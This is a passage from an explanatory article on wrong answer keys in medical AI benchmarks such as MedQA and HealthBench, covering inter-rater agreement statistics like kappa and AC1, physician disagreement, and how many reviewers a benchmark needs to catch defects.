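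Some doubtful questions passed review. In one printed example, a diabetic man has occasional low blood sugar, and the question asks which drug in his current regimen is the most likely cause. Four of the ten options are drugs he isn't taking. The keyed answer is aspirin, which rarely lowers blood sugar at the low doses usually given after a coronary stent. Zuo and colleagues present GPT-4o's answer, the beta-blocker atenolol, as a failure to understand the question. Adding options also makes a second right answer more likely. In another example, an older man finds sleep less refreshing than he used to, and the keyed answer is a fall in melatonin, but the options also include a fall in growth hormone, which is normal with age too.

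### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Review | Who reviewed | What they checked against | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Saab and colleagues | At least three primary care physicians per question | Their own knowledge, then the key | 7.4% (unanimous) to 20.9% (majority) |
| MMLU health subjects, Gema and colleagues | Authors of the paper | The original source or a trusted reference | 0% to 57%, by subject |
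| MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues | Licensed physicians | The question before rewording | 4.8% removed, up to about 21% flagged |

The last column's figures of 4.8% for MedXpertQA and 7.4% for MedQA don't show which benchmark was cleaner, because they count different things. The first counts questions that the physicians chose not to repair, and the second counts questions that a simulated committee unanimously judged faulty. MedQA's rate nearly triples under a different voting rule applied to the same physicians' ratings. The rate for MedCalc-Bench is higher, at about 27% of its test answers in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), but those answers are calculated values, and language models did the first round of checking.

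How questions are selected also affects the share that are faulty. A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because people and models who know the medicine are marked wrong. Zuo and colleagues kept questions that examinees and models often missed, so their filter would tend to keep questions with wrong keys. Suppose the original question banks were very accurate, with only 1% of their 37,543 keys wrong, or about 375. If two thirds of those questions survived the difficulty filters, they would make up about 5% of the 4,737 questions that went on to expert review.

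Small samples also make these error rates uncertain. The annotators found no wrong answer keys in 100 of MMLU's professional medicine questions, which resemble MedQA's. If the true rate were 2.9%, as in MedQA, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in 20. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the MMLU questions have fewer wrong keys, and it is weaker still if the annotators missed errors that a physician would have noticed.

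### What wrong keys do to a score

The effect of wrong keys on a score depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the share of questions with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions, and *m* the chance that the model gives the answer in a wrong key. Then:

observed accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dm*

If *d* = 0.029, as in the MedQA relabelling, a model that gets 98% of the sound questions right and matches a wrong key one time in five will score about 95.7%. The sound questions contribute 0.971 × 0.98 = 0.9516 and the others 0.029 × 0.2 = 0.0058. The wrong keys lower the score by 2.3 points, more than the model's own mistakes do. A model that always gave the medically correct answer would score 97.1%, because it would never match a wrong key.

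The value of *m* is hard to estimate, and one in five may be too low for MedQA. If all of Med-Gemini's improvement from 91.1% to 91.8% came from removing wrong keys, the formula gives an *m* of about 0.68. It could be this high because Med-Gemini had trained on more than 10,000 other MedQA questions and may have learned which answers the question banks tend to prefer. Or the physicians may have been mistaken about some of the roughly 37 keys, and the model matched those keys because they were right. In virology, the same calculation gives an *m* of about 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 60% on the whole subject and 91% on its sound questions. This figure covers every kind of fault, not only wrong keys, but a lower value makes sense where many of the keys are plainly absurd.

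There is more evidence that models often match doubtful keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered the MedQA test set, and only 12 questions were missed by every model. If about 37 keys are wrong, then 25 or more of those wrong keys must each have been matched by at least one model.

Differences in *m* can reverse a ranking. With the same 2.9% of wrong keys, a second model that gets 97% of the sound questions right but matches 70% of the wrong keys would score 96.2%, half a point above the better model in the first example. On the worst questions, though, models tend to miss the key together, which doesn't change their ranking. Across the four benchmarks in *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer instead of the key.

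Llama 3.1 405B's two ranks in the virology results are not directly comparable. It placed 16th on a long leaderboard before the faulty questions were removed, and first on a list of ten models afterward. Only 43 sound questions were left, and about three questions separated first place from tenth.

The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy on sound questions from a published score. o1 scored 96.52% on the Vals AI table, which uses a different sample of MedQA. Assuming that 2.9% of the keys in that sample are also wrong, o1's accuracy on the sound questions would be between 96.4%, if it matched all of the wrong keys, and 99.4%, if it matched none. That three-point range is about the same as the gap between first and 22nd place in the table.

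## What agreement between reviewers shows

An estimate of how many answer keys are wrong depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' verdicts. Benchmark papers usually support those verdicts by reporting how often the reviewers agreed. Several statistics measure agreement, and two popular ones can give values of 0.16 and 0.91 for the same set of verdicts.

### Five measures

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Reviewers who pass almost everything will agree most of the time, whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement expected if each reviewer had flagged as many questions as they did, but chosen them at random. Gwet's AC1 also subtracts chance agreement, but its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the verdicts become more one-sided.

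Let *a* and *b* be the shares of questions that the two reviewers flag, and *f* the average of the two. Then:

raw agreement *P* = (questions both flag + questions both pass) / all questions

kappa = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *C* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

AC1 = (*P* − *G*) / (1 − *G*), where *G* = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers, with missing verdicts, and with graded scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between groups, such as the questions or the reviewers. Kappa, AC1, and alpha are all 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

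### A worked example

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 questions. Each flags five as defective, and they have one flag in common.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A passes | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two reviewers each flagged five of the 100 questions and gave the same verdict on 92, so raw agreement is 92%. If each had placed those five flags at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and comes to (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.16. AC1 uses a chance term of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, which gives (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), about 0.91.

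When both raters flag at the same rate, AC1 uses the probability that they disagree by chance where kappa uses the probability that they agree by chance, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The two chance terms, 0.095 for AC1 and 0.905 for kappa, therefore add up to 1.

Many papers label these numbers using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. On that scale, 0.16 is "slight" agreement and 0.91 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. The choice of statistic can change the label even in less extreme data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters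 judging schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

Medical benchmark papers also use the scale this way. For *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate diagnostic questions written by a language model and choose the more trustworthy of two model answers. The average AC1 was 0.69, which the researchers interpreted as substantial agreement. Kappa for the same judgments could be much lower if most ratings fell in the same category.

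### Why rare defects pull the measures apart

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) worked out how kappa depends on how common the trait being rated is. Suppose two reviewers each judge 95% of sound questions and 95% of defective ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of questions however many are defective, because both are right on 90.25% and both are wrong on 0.25%. By Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.81 if half the questions are defective and 0.33 if 3% are.

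Gwet regards this drop as a fault in kappa, since the reviewers are just as skilled in both cases. But their flags deserve more doubt when defects are rare than when half the questions are defective. Among 1,000 questions with 30 defects, each reviewer would on average flag 28.5 of the defective questions and 48.5 of the sound ones, so nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

AC1 is based on the assumption that chance agreement happens only when a rater guesses. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the verdicts are spread. A rater tossing a coin would flag about half the cases, so one who flags 5% was presumably sure about most of them. This inference is reasonable for a doctor ruling out a rare disease with a reliable test, but less so for a reviewer who skims 100 questions and passes nearly all of them. Two reviewers who each flagged five questions at random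 would average an AC1 of about 0.9, almost the same as the pair in the table.

In Gwet's own example, two raters classify 125 people as plus or minus. They agree on plus for 118 and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but a statistic closely related to kappa is slightly below zero, which Gwet calls a paradox. If the purpose were to find defective questions and minus meant "defective", a figure near zero would be fair, because the raters would have flagged seven questions between them without agreeing on any.

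Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favour AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, based on three evaluators' judgments of 57 randomised trials. Recognising the common type is part of classifying a trial's design, but when reviewers search for defects, agreeing on which questions are sound is easier than agreeing on which are defective.

A paper on defects should therefore print the four counts in the table separately for each kind of defect. Readers can use them to compute any of these statistics, and also how often a question flagged by one reviewer was flagged by the other, which is simpler and more useful. In the example, that is one time in five. The counts also show how little evidence there is. If two reviewers each flagged five questions at random, they would share at least one flag about 23% of the time, so a single shared flag is weak evidence that they recognised the same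 defects. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting two or more measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. If they don't, readers need the counts to see why.

### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because none of these statistics takes the right answer into account. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, meaning consistent ratings, from validity, which requires an outside standard to compare the ratings with. In Shao and colleagues' study, all four students counted four reasoning steps in the heart-failure question that can't be answered without its missing graph. Griot and colleagues' two physicians gave almost identical ratings to questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Reviewers who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes, which raise agreement as much as shared correct judgments do. Showing every reviewer the official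 answer, as in the MedQA relabelling, also raises agreement.

When a yes-or-no question has a right answer, the rate at which two reviewers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. One of them must be wrong each time they differ, so a pair who differ on 20% of questions are wrong in at least 10% of their combined verdicts. Their real error rate could be much higher, because they may also both be wrong on questions where they agree.

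This reasoning fails when there is no single right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 clinical dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable. A language model drafted them, and physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed. One dilemma is about a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The physician must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. Hospital policy and state law permit either.

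Twenty-five US physicians answered all 50 dilemmas without seeing one another's choices. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244, and in 24 dilemmas no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. This low agreement mostly means that Chandak and colleagues succeeded in finding hard choices. A similar kappa among reviewers checking anatomy questions would suggest that some of them were careless or didn't know enough anatomy.

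### How physicians marked HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the largest source of evidence on how often physicians disagree when they mark model answers. Most of its criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. Physicians marked whether model replies met these 34, so researchers can compare automated markers with human ones.

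Two careful markers could differ on an example in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. One criterion requires the reply to provide instructions for safety monitoring. The sample reply advises her to check her blood sugar before meals and at bedtime, lists the symptoms of low blood sugar and suggests carrying glucose tablets. The example marks the criterion as met, but a stricter physician might object that the reply never gives the blood sugar reading at which she should act.

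In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, even though OpenAI had selected these criteria for strong agreement among physicians.

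When two physicians disagree, an automated marker can match only one of them. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so no marker could match more than about 89% of their marks, however good it is. This limit also affects research outside OpenAI. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 to mark 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical topics, and compared automated markers with 6,200 physician marks from the HealthBench file.

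Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the marks comes from, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance (the intraclass correlation), which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a benchmark builder would gain almost nothing by screening markers for strictness.

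The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variance in physicians' marks. This is mostly unsurprising, because replies meet some criteria much more often than others. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. In the marks themselves, 81.8% of the variance was left unexplained.

### What the leftover share mixes together

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as the sum of pattern noise and occasion noise. Pattern noise is a physician's own consistent reaction to a particular case. Occasion noise would make the same physician mark the same case differently on another day.

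The leftover 81.8% must also include differences between cases, because their model has no term for the case. If one reply clearly explains how to treat low blood sugar and another never mentions it, every physician may mark the first as met and the second as not met. The physicians agree completely, but the difference between the two marks is still counted in the 81.8%.

Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the leftover 81.8% is disagreement. For yes-or-no marks, the chance that two physicians differ on a case is twice the variance within cases. About 22% of pairs differ, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or around 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4 points for general strictness leaves about 59 points of disagreement over the particular case, which is still the largest component. The remaining 23 or so points are real differences between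 replies, which the physicians agreed on.

Two marks per case can't show whether most disputes come from an occasional odd mark or from cases with no clear answer. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians marked the reply, so nearly every dispute is one against one, with no majority. The overall rate of disagreement fits both explanations. Two physicians chosen at random would differ about 22.5% of the time if every case had 87% of physicians on one side, but also if 45% of cases split physicians evenly and the rest were unanimous. Collecting five or ten marks per case on a modest sample would distinguish between the two.

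Separating pattern noise from occasion noise takes a different experiment, in which physicians mark the same cases again some weeks later. No physician in the HealthBench data marked a case twice. If physicians reversed about 22% of their own marks, occasion noise could account for all of the disagreement between them, but if they almost never did, the disagreement would reflect stable differences in judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the leftover share. They base this on pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. This shows that experts can often disagree with themselves, but the 20% to 40% estimate is a guess based on another specialty and some of its hardest slides.

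### Missing context and real uncertainty

For some of the conversations, physicians had separately agreed on whether the conversation involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. This let Borgohain and Mariathas compare 8,526 cases.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | (reference) |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
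| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Reviewers disagreed on 28% of cases when context was missing, compared with 13.2% in conversations without uncertainty. The odds of disagreement, meaning the ratio of disputed to undisputed cases, were about two and a half times as high when context was missing. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to these odds.

The physicians' task explains the second result, which seems odd at first. They were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, and two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply explained that the evidence was mixed. The finding therefore doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions about the next best step, where medical uncertainty directly affects the answer.

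The effect of missing context is also less certain than the odds ratio suggests. Criteria about asking for more context were the most disputed group, at 30.0%, and they presumably apply mainly to conversations that lack context, so some of the extra disputes may come from those criteria. Researchers could test this by adding the missing facts to half of the conversations and having physicians mark new replies under the same criteria.

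Even taken at face value, the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputes from features such as reply length and criterion wording. Their best result from such features was 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A benchmark builder could reduce disputes by supplying missing facts, but most would remain, and there is no good way yet to predict them from the text.

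### Disputed labels in two other benchmarks

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a model can reach a diagnosis from brain and spine imaging. The model starts with the patient's history and requests scans one at a time. Physicians labelled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary, and part of a model's score is the share of essential scans it requested. Two physicians working independently chose the same label 75.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.360. These two figures imply that they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance, so one label was probably much more common than the others.

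Most conflicts were over whether something was essential or optional, which directly affects the score. If one physician considers two scans essential and another adds a third, a model that requests only the first two scores either 100% or 67%, depending on whose list is used.

The physicians also labelled how rare and how difficult each case was. They agreed more often on rarity (67.3%) than on difficulty (61.3%), but kappa was lower for rarity (0.187 compared with 0.267). About three quarters of the cases in the final set are labelled "rare", so two physicians could often agree by choosing that label without much thought.

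Each case has several labels, which gives reviewers more chances to disagree, and 182 of the 211 cases went to senior physicians for a final decision. Contradictions remained in 20 cases even after that, and the evaluation excluded them. The other 191 have one label for each scan, which makes scoring possible. The final labels don't show whether everyone considered a scan essential or a senior physician moved it into that category.

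The dilemmas written by Chandak and colleagues also depend on labels. Each option is labelled as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. Chandak and colleagues use these labels to infer which values a physician or a model puts first. Eight physicians later relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels or each other's. Their average pairwise agreement was 59.0%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527.

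Raw agreement was much lower than for the scans in *DDx-TRACE*, but chance-corrected agreement was higher. The two chance-corrected figures aren't strictly comparable, but this one is higher partly because this version of alpha treats the tags as a scale, with neutral in the middle. In 83% of disagreements, one physician chose neutral and the other didn't. The other 17%, about 7% of all comparisons, were between "promotes" and "violates". The physicians mostly disagreed about whether an effect was large enough to mention, and seldom about its direction. All eight had helped to build or approve the benchmark, so newcomers who hadn't discussed what the tags mean might agree less.

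### Voting on disagreement or keeping it

Some researchers see disagreement between experts mainly as noise. Borgohain and Mariathas take their categories from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which treats unwanted variation in professional judgment as error. If a mark depends on which physician was available or how tired they were, there is little reason to preserve it. More marks and a majority vote will bring the result closer to what the profession would decide. A benchmark also needs a score, and a single answer per question gives the simplest score.

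Others argue that disagreement often contains information about the question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite several papers that take this view, including work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who trace disagreement to unclear content, incomplete instructions and real differences between annotators. On this view, a benchmark should keep the full distribution of answers. If 13 of 25 physicians choose one option and 12 choose another, a key set by majority vote marks a model wrong for agreeing with the 12, just as it would for choosing an option that all 25 rejected. Script concordance tests avoid this by giving partial credit.

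Chandak and colleagues deliberately kept the split between physicians, which led to a finding that a vote would have hidden. They put each dilemma to 12 models ten times. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were. Individual physicians might be just as consistent, but the study couldn't test this because no physician answered the same dilemma twice. The worry is that patients who all consult one model would get the same priorities every time, instead of the range they would encounter by seeing different doctors.

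Keeping the split also causes problems when there are only two marks, because a 1–1 result could reflect a real difference of medical opinion or one physician's mistake. Recording it as "half of physicians say yes" could count a mistake as an opinion. The argument for keeping disagreement is much stronger with 25 physicians per case than with HealthBench's usual two.

Both sides also tend to assume the question will stay as written. For many defects, neither a vote nor partial credit is the right response. Reviewers can look up in a textbook which nerve controls chewing, and one who has done so should prevail over two who haven't. In the Addison's disease question, a majority vote would turn one guess about how ill the man is into the official answer, and partial credit would reward both guesses. Reviewers would do better to add the missing detail.

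Some disputes persist after reviewers have checked the facts and repaired the wording. If they come from competing values, as in the case of the premature baby, the spread of answers is the most accurate answer key available. If they come from lapses of attention, collecting more verdicts and taking a majority vote will help. Often nobody will know the cause when the benchmark is released. That is a good reason to publish every reviewer's original verdict alongside the final label, since readers can't recover a 13–12 split from the label alone.

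## How many reviewers are needed

A benchmark builder choosing the size of a panel needs to know how likely one reviewer is to notice a defect that is really there. This is the detection probability, *p*. If reviewers work alone and a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, all *n* of them miss a defect with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance that at least one notices = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

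Three reviewers would miss fewer than one defect in 100 if *p* were 0.8, but about one in three if *p* were 0.3.

### How often one clinician notices an error

To measure *p*, researchers need texts with known errors, usually ones they inserted themselves. Biro and colleagues used such texts in a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, which puts *p* at about one third.

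The errors were not all subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked signs of a blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited it but left the error in.

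*p* may be higher for benchmark reviewers, who are looking for faults and have no patients waiting for a reply. But Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because so many of the drafts were sound, and most benchmarks have an even higher share of sound questions.

Reviewers who know to look for faults can also miss most of them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major methodological errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so *p* was again about 0.3. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, likewise concluded that training may improve error detection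 slightly.

Doctors did much better in an experiment closer to question review. In *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), two doctors searched 569 clinical notes for errors. The notes came from a test set in which about half contained one planted error. One doctor flagged 83% of the notes with a wrong diagnosis and 72% of those with a wrong treatment. The other flagged 72% and 73%. The lowest rate was 43%, for notes naming the wrong infectious organism, but the whole test set has only 18 of those.

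Most of the notes in MEDEC come from MedQA questions. Annotators first excluded questions with errors or ambiguities, then wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the case description. Spotting a wrong answer in a note is much like spotting a wrong answer key, except that the doctor doesn't see the other options. The experiment provides no evidence about missing figures or questions with two right answers.

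The doctors' high detection rates came with many false alarms. They flagged about 81% and 71% of the faulty notes (weighted by type of error), and their overall accuracy was 80% and 72%. If about half of the notes they read were faulty, they must also have flagged roughly a quarter of the sound ones. Reviewers who find an error in every other note probably become suspicious of all of them, which raises both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate. A reviewer's *p* is therefore not fixed, and a paper that reports it should also report the false-alarm rate.

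Some of the detections were also accidental. In one note, about a 50-year-old woman with anaemia, heartburn and a fast pulse, the planted error was a test for blood in the stool instead of a referral for endoscopy. One doctor passed the note, and the other flagged it for a different reason, the lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy. Among notes with errors in the next step of management, this second doctor flagged 83% but picked out the wrong sentence in more than a quarter of those flagged. Reviewers of benchmark questions should therefore have to describe the defect, not just mark the question as faulty.

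### The effect of the voting rule

These experiments suggest values of *p* from 0.3 to 0.8, and a cautious benchmark builder would plan for 0.3. Suppose that three independent reviewers read 1,000 questions, of which 50 have defects. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each defect and wrongly flags 5% of the sound questions.

| A question counts as defective if | Chance of catching a defect | Defects found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
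|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer flags it | 66% | 33 | 135 |
| at least two flag it | 22% | 11 | 7 |
| all three flag it | 3% | 1 | fewer than 1 |

The first percentage is 1 − 0.7³. The second adds the chance that exactly two reviewers notice (3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%) to the chance that all three do (0.3³, or 2.7%).

None of the rules gives the true defect rate of 5%. The first gives 17%, the second 1.8% and the third 0.15%. Changing the voting rule also raised the measured defect rate in the MedQA relabelling, from 7.4% to as much as 20.9%.

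Adding reviewers while keeping majority voting makes detection worse here. With five reviewers, the chance that at least three notice a defect falls to 16%. Each reviewer is more likely to miss the defect than to notice it, so a majority becomes more likely to miss it as the panel grows. If each reviewer had an 80% chance of noticing it (*p* = 0.8), going from three reviewers to five would raise the majority's detection rate from 90% to 94%.

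Under the any-flag rule, catching 95% of defects takes nine reviewers, who would also raise false alarms on about 350 of the 950 sound questions. A less demanding approach is to treat a single flag as a reason to check the question, not as a verdict. Three reviewers would flag about 168 questions, a sixth of the benchmark, and someone could then check these against textbooks and guidelines. This would remove most of the false alarms without losing many real defects. If nobody can do the checking, five reviewers with a threshold of two flags would find about 24 defects and raise 21 false alarms.

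### When reviewers miss the same defects

All these figures assume that reviewers miss defects independently of one another, which is too optimistic because some defects are harder to see than others. In Schroter and colleagues' study, reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients were assigned to treatments, more often than any other error in all three papers.

Suppose that 40% of a benchmark's defects are fairly obvious, with a *p* of 0.6, and the rest are subtle, with a *p* of 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but three reviewers now catch 54% of the defects instead of 66%, because they tend to find the same obvious ones. Nine reviewers catch 77%, and it takes 24 to catch 95%. Majority voting by three reviewers catches 28% instead of 22%, because at least two of them often flag the obvious defects.

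Shared training has a similar effect. Reviewers who learned from the same textbook will pass the same outdated dose. The mathematics is simplest when reviewers give scores and the builder averages them. If every reviewer's errors are equally large and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*, then:

effective number of reviewers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten reviewers count as ten if *r* is 0, but as one if *r* is 1, because they all make the same error. For values in between, the effective number of reviewers can never exceed 1/*r*, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives for experts who estimate probabilities. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown, more generally, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

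The German benchmark MedQADE allows a rough estimate of *r* among physicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged, without discussion, whether five language models had answered the same 200 questions correctly. On average, two physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time, and one physician matched the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time. If they had departed from the majority independently, two physicians would have agreed only about 79% of the time. The extra agreement implies that they tended to depart from the majority on the same answers, with a correlation of about 0.23.

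With that correlation, three physicians are worth about two independent ones, five are worth 2.6 and ten are worth 3.3. No panel of this kind, however large, could be worth more than about 4.3. Because the estimate treats the majority as correct, it leaves out any mistake that most of the ten physicians shared, so the true correlation may be higher.

The reliability figures that many papers report can't be used as this *r*, because they measure how much raters agree, whether or not they are right. For example, in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. The reliability of the accuracy scores was 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the average of all five.

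A wrong hint can also push reviewers towards the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms next to ratings they believed came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

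Majority voting doesn't help when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If three reviewers are each right 82.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right 45.5% of the time, the majority is right only 43% of the time, and at 19.8% it is right about 10% of the time. Reviewers who see a wrong answer key before judging the question may also be misled in the same way, so their errors would not be independent.

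Panels of language models have a lower ceiling, at least on one kind of task. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a test by Kohli in which nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, *r* is about 0.44, nearly twice the estimate for the MedQADE physicians.

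### Why a different specialty helps

*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) divides a panel's error into a part caused by individual mistakes, which shrinks as the panel grows, and a part caused by correlation between experts, which stays the same however many similar experts join. Adding experts from a different group can reduce the second part.

Suppose all reviewers are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 between two generalists and 0.1 between a generalist and a specialist. Three generalists are then equivalent to 1.7 independent reviewers, and adding a fourth raises this to only 1.8. Two generalists and a specialist are equivalent to 2.1, which is more than four generalists.

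The difference is larger when the generalists are all likely to miss the same error. For example, four medical students read the question about how many lobes form a tooth, and none objected to its key. If one doctor has a 10% chance of noticing such an error, three doctors have a 27% chance and four have a 34% chance. Making the fourth reviewer a dentist with a 70% chance raises the total to 78%. The dentist will add little on heart failure, so a benchmark builder gains most by sending each question to at least one reviewer who works in its field.

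### Estimating what the panel missed

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of how many defects neither of them found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks. For defects:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects, reviewer B finds 18, and nine are on both lists. B found nine of A's 20, or 45%. If B also found 45% of all the defects, the total is 18 / 0.45, or 40. Together they found 29 different defects, so they missed about 11.

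The estimate is very uncertain when the overlap is small. If two reviewers each find five defects, the formula gives a total of 25 when they found one defect in common and 12.5 when they found two. The method also depends on several assumptions, and the errors can be large when those don't hold.

Someone has to remove the false alarms before the formula is used. In the earlier example with 50 defects in 1,000 questions, each reviewer would flag about 62 questions, of which only 15 have defects. Both reviewers would flag about seven of the same questions, mostly because they noticed the same defect. Putting all these flags into the formula gives an estimate of nearly 570 defects instead of 50. Reviewers also have to agree on what the defect is, because two people who object to different things in the same question haven't found the same defect.

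The estimate also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. With the mixture of obvious and subtle defects described above, each reviewer would still find 15 of the 50, but they would share 7.5 on average instead of 4.5. The estimate would then be 30, and a builder who had found 22 or 23 defects would think the job was three quarters done when it was less than half done. Copying also inflates the overlap, so the overlap is useless if B saw A's verdicts. Reviewers from different specialties, such as a dentist and a cardiologist, may find few of the same defects, which makes the estimate too high. For two reviewers of the same kind, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

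Finding no defects in a sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 6% of a large benchmark's questions were defective, a random sample of 50 would contain no defects about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 50 therefore rules out only defect rates above about 6%. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% requires a clean sample of about 300.

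This assumes that the reviewer finds every defect in the sample. If the chance of noticing a given defect, *p*, is 0.3, a clean report on 50 questions only shows that the rate of defects the reviewer would notice is below 6%, and the true rate could be as high as 19%. If three independent reviewers flagged nothing, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 9%.

Planting defects in the questions, as Biro and colleagues did in their drafts, is a more direct way to find out what reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted defects, the estimate for *p* is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 45%. The planted defects should resemble the real ones, because a test with only spelling mistakes would measure how well reviewers proofread.

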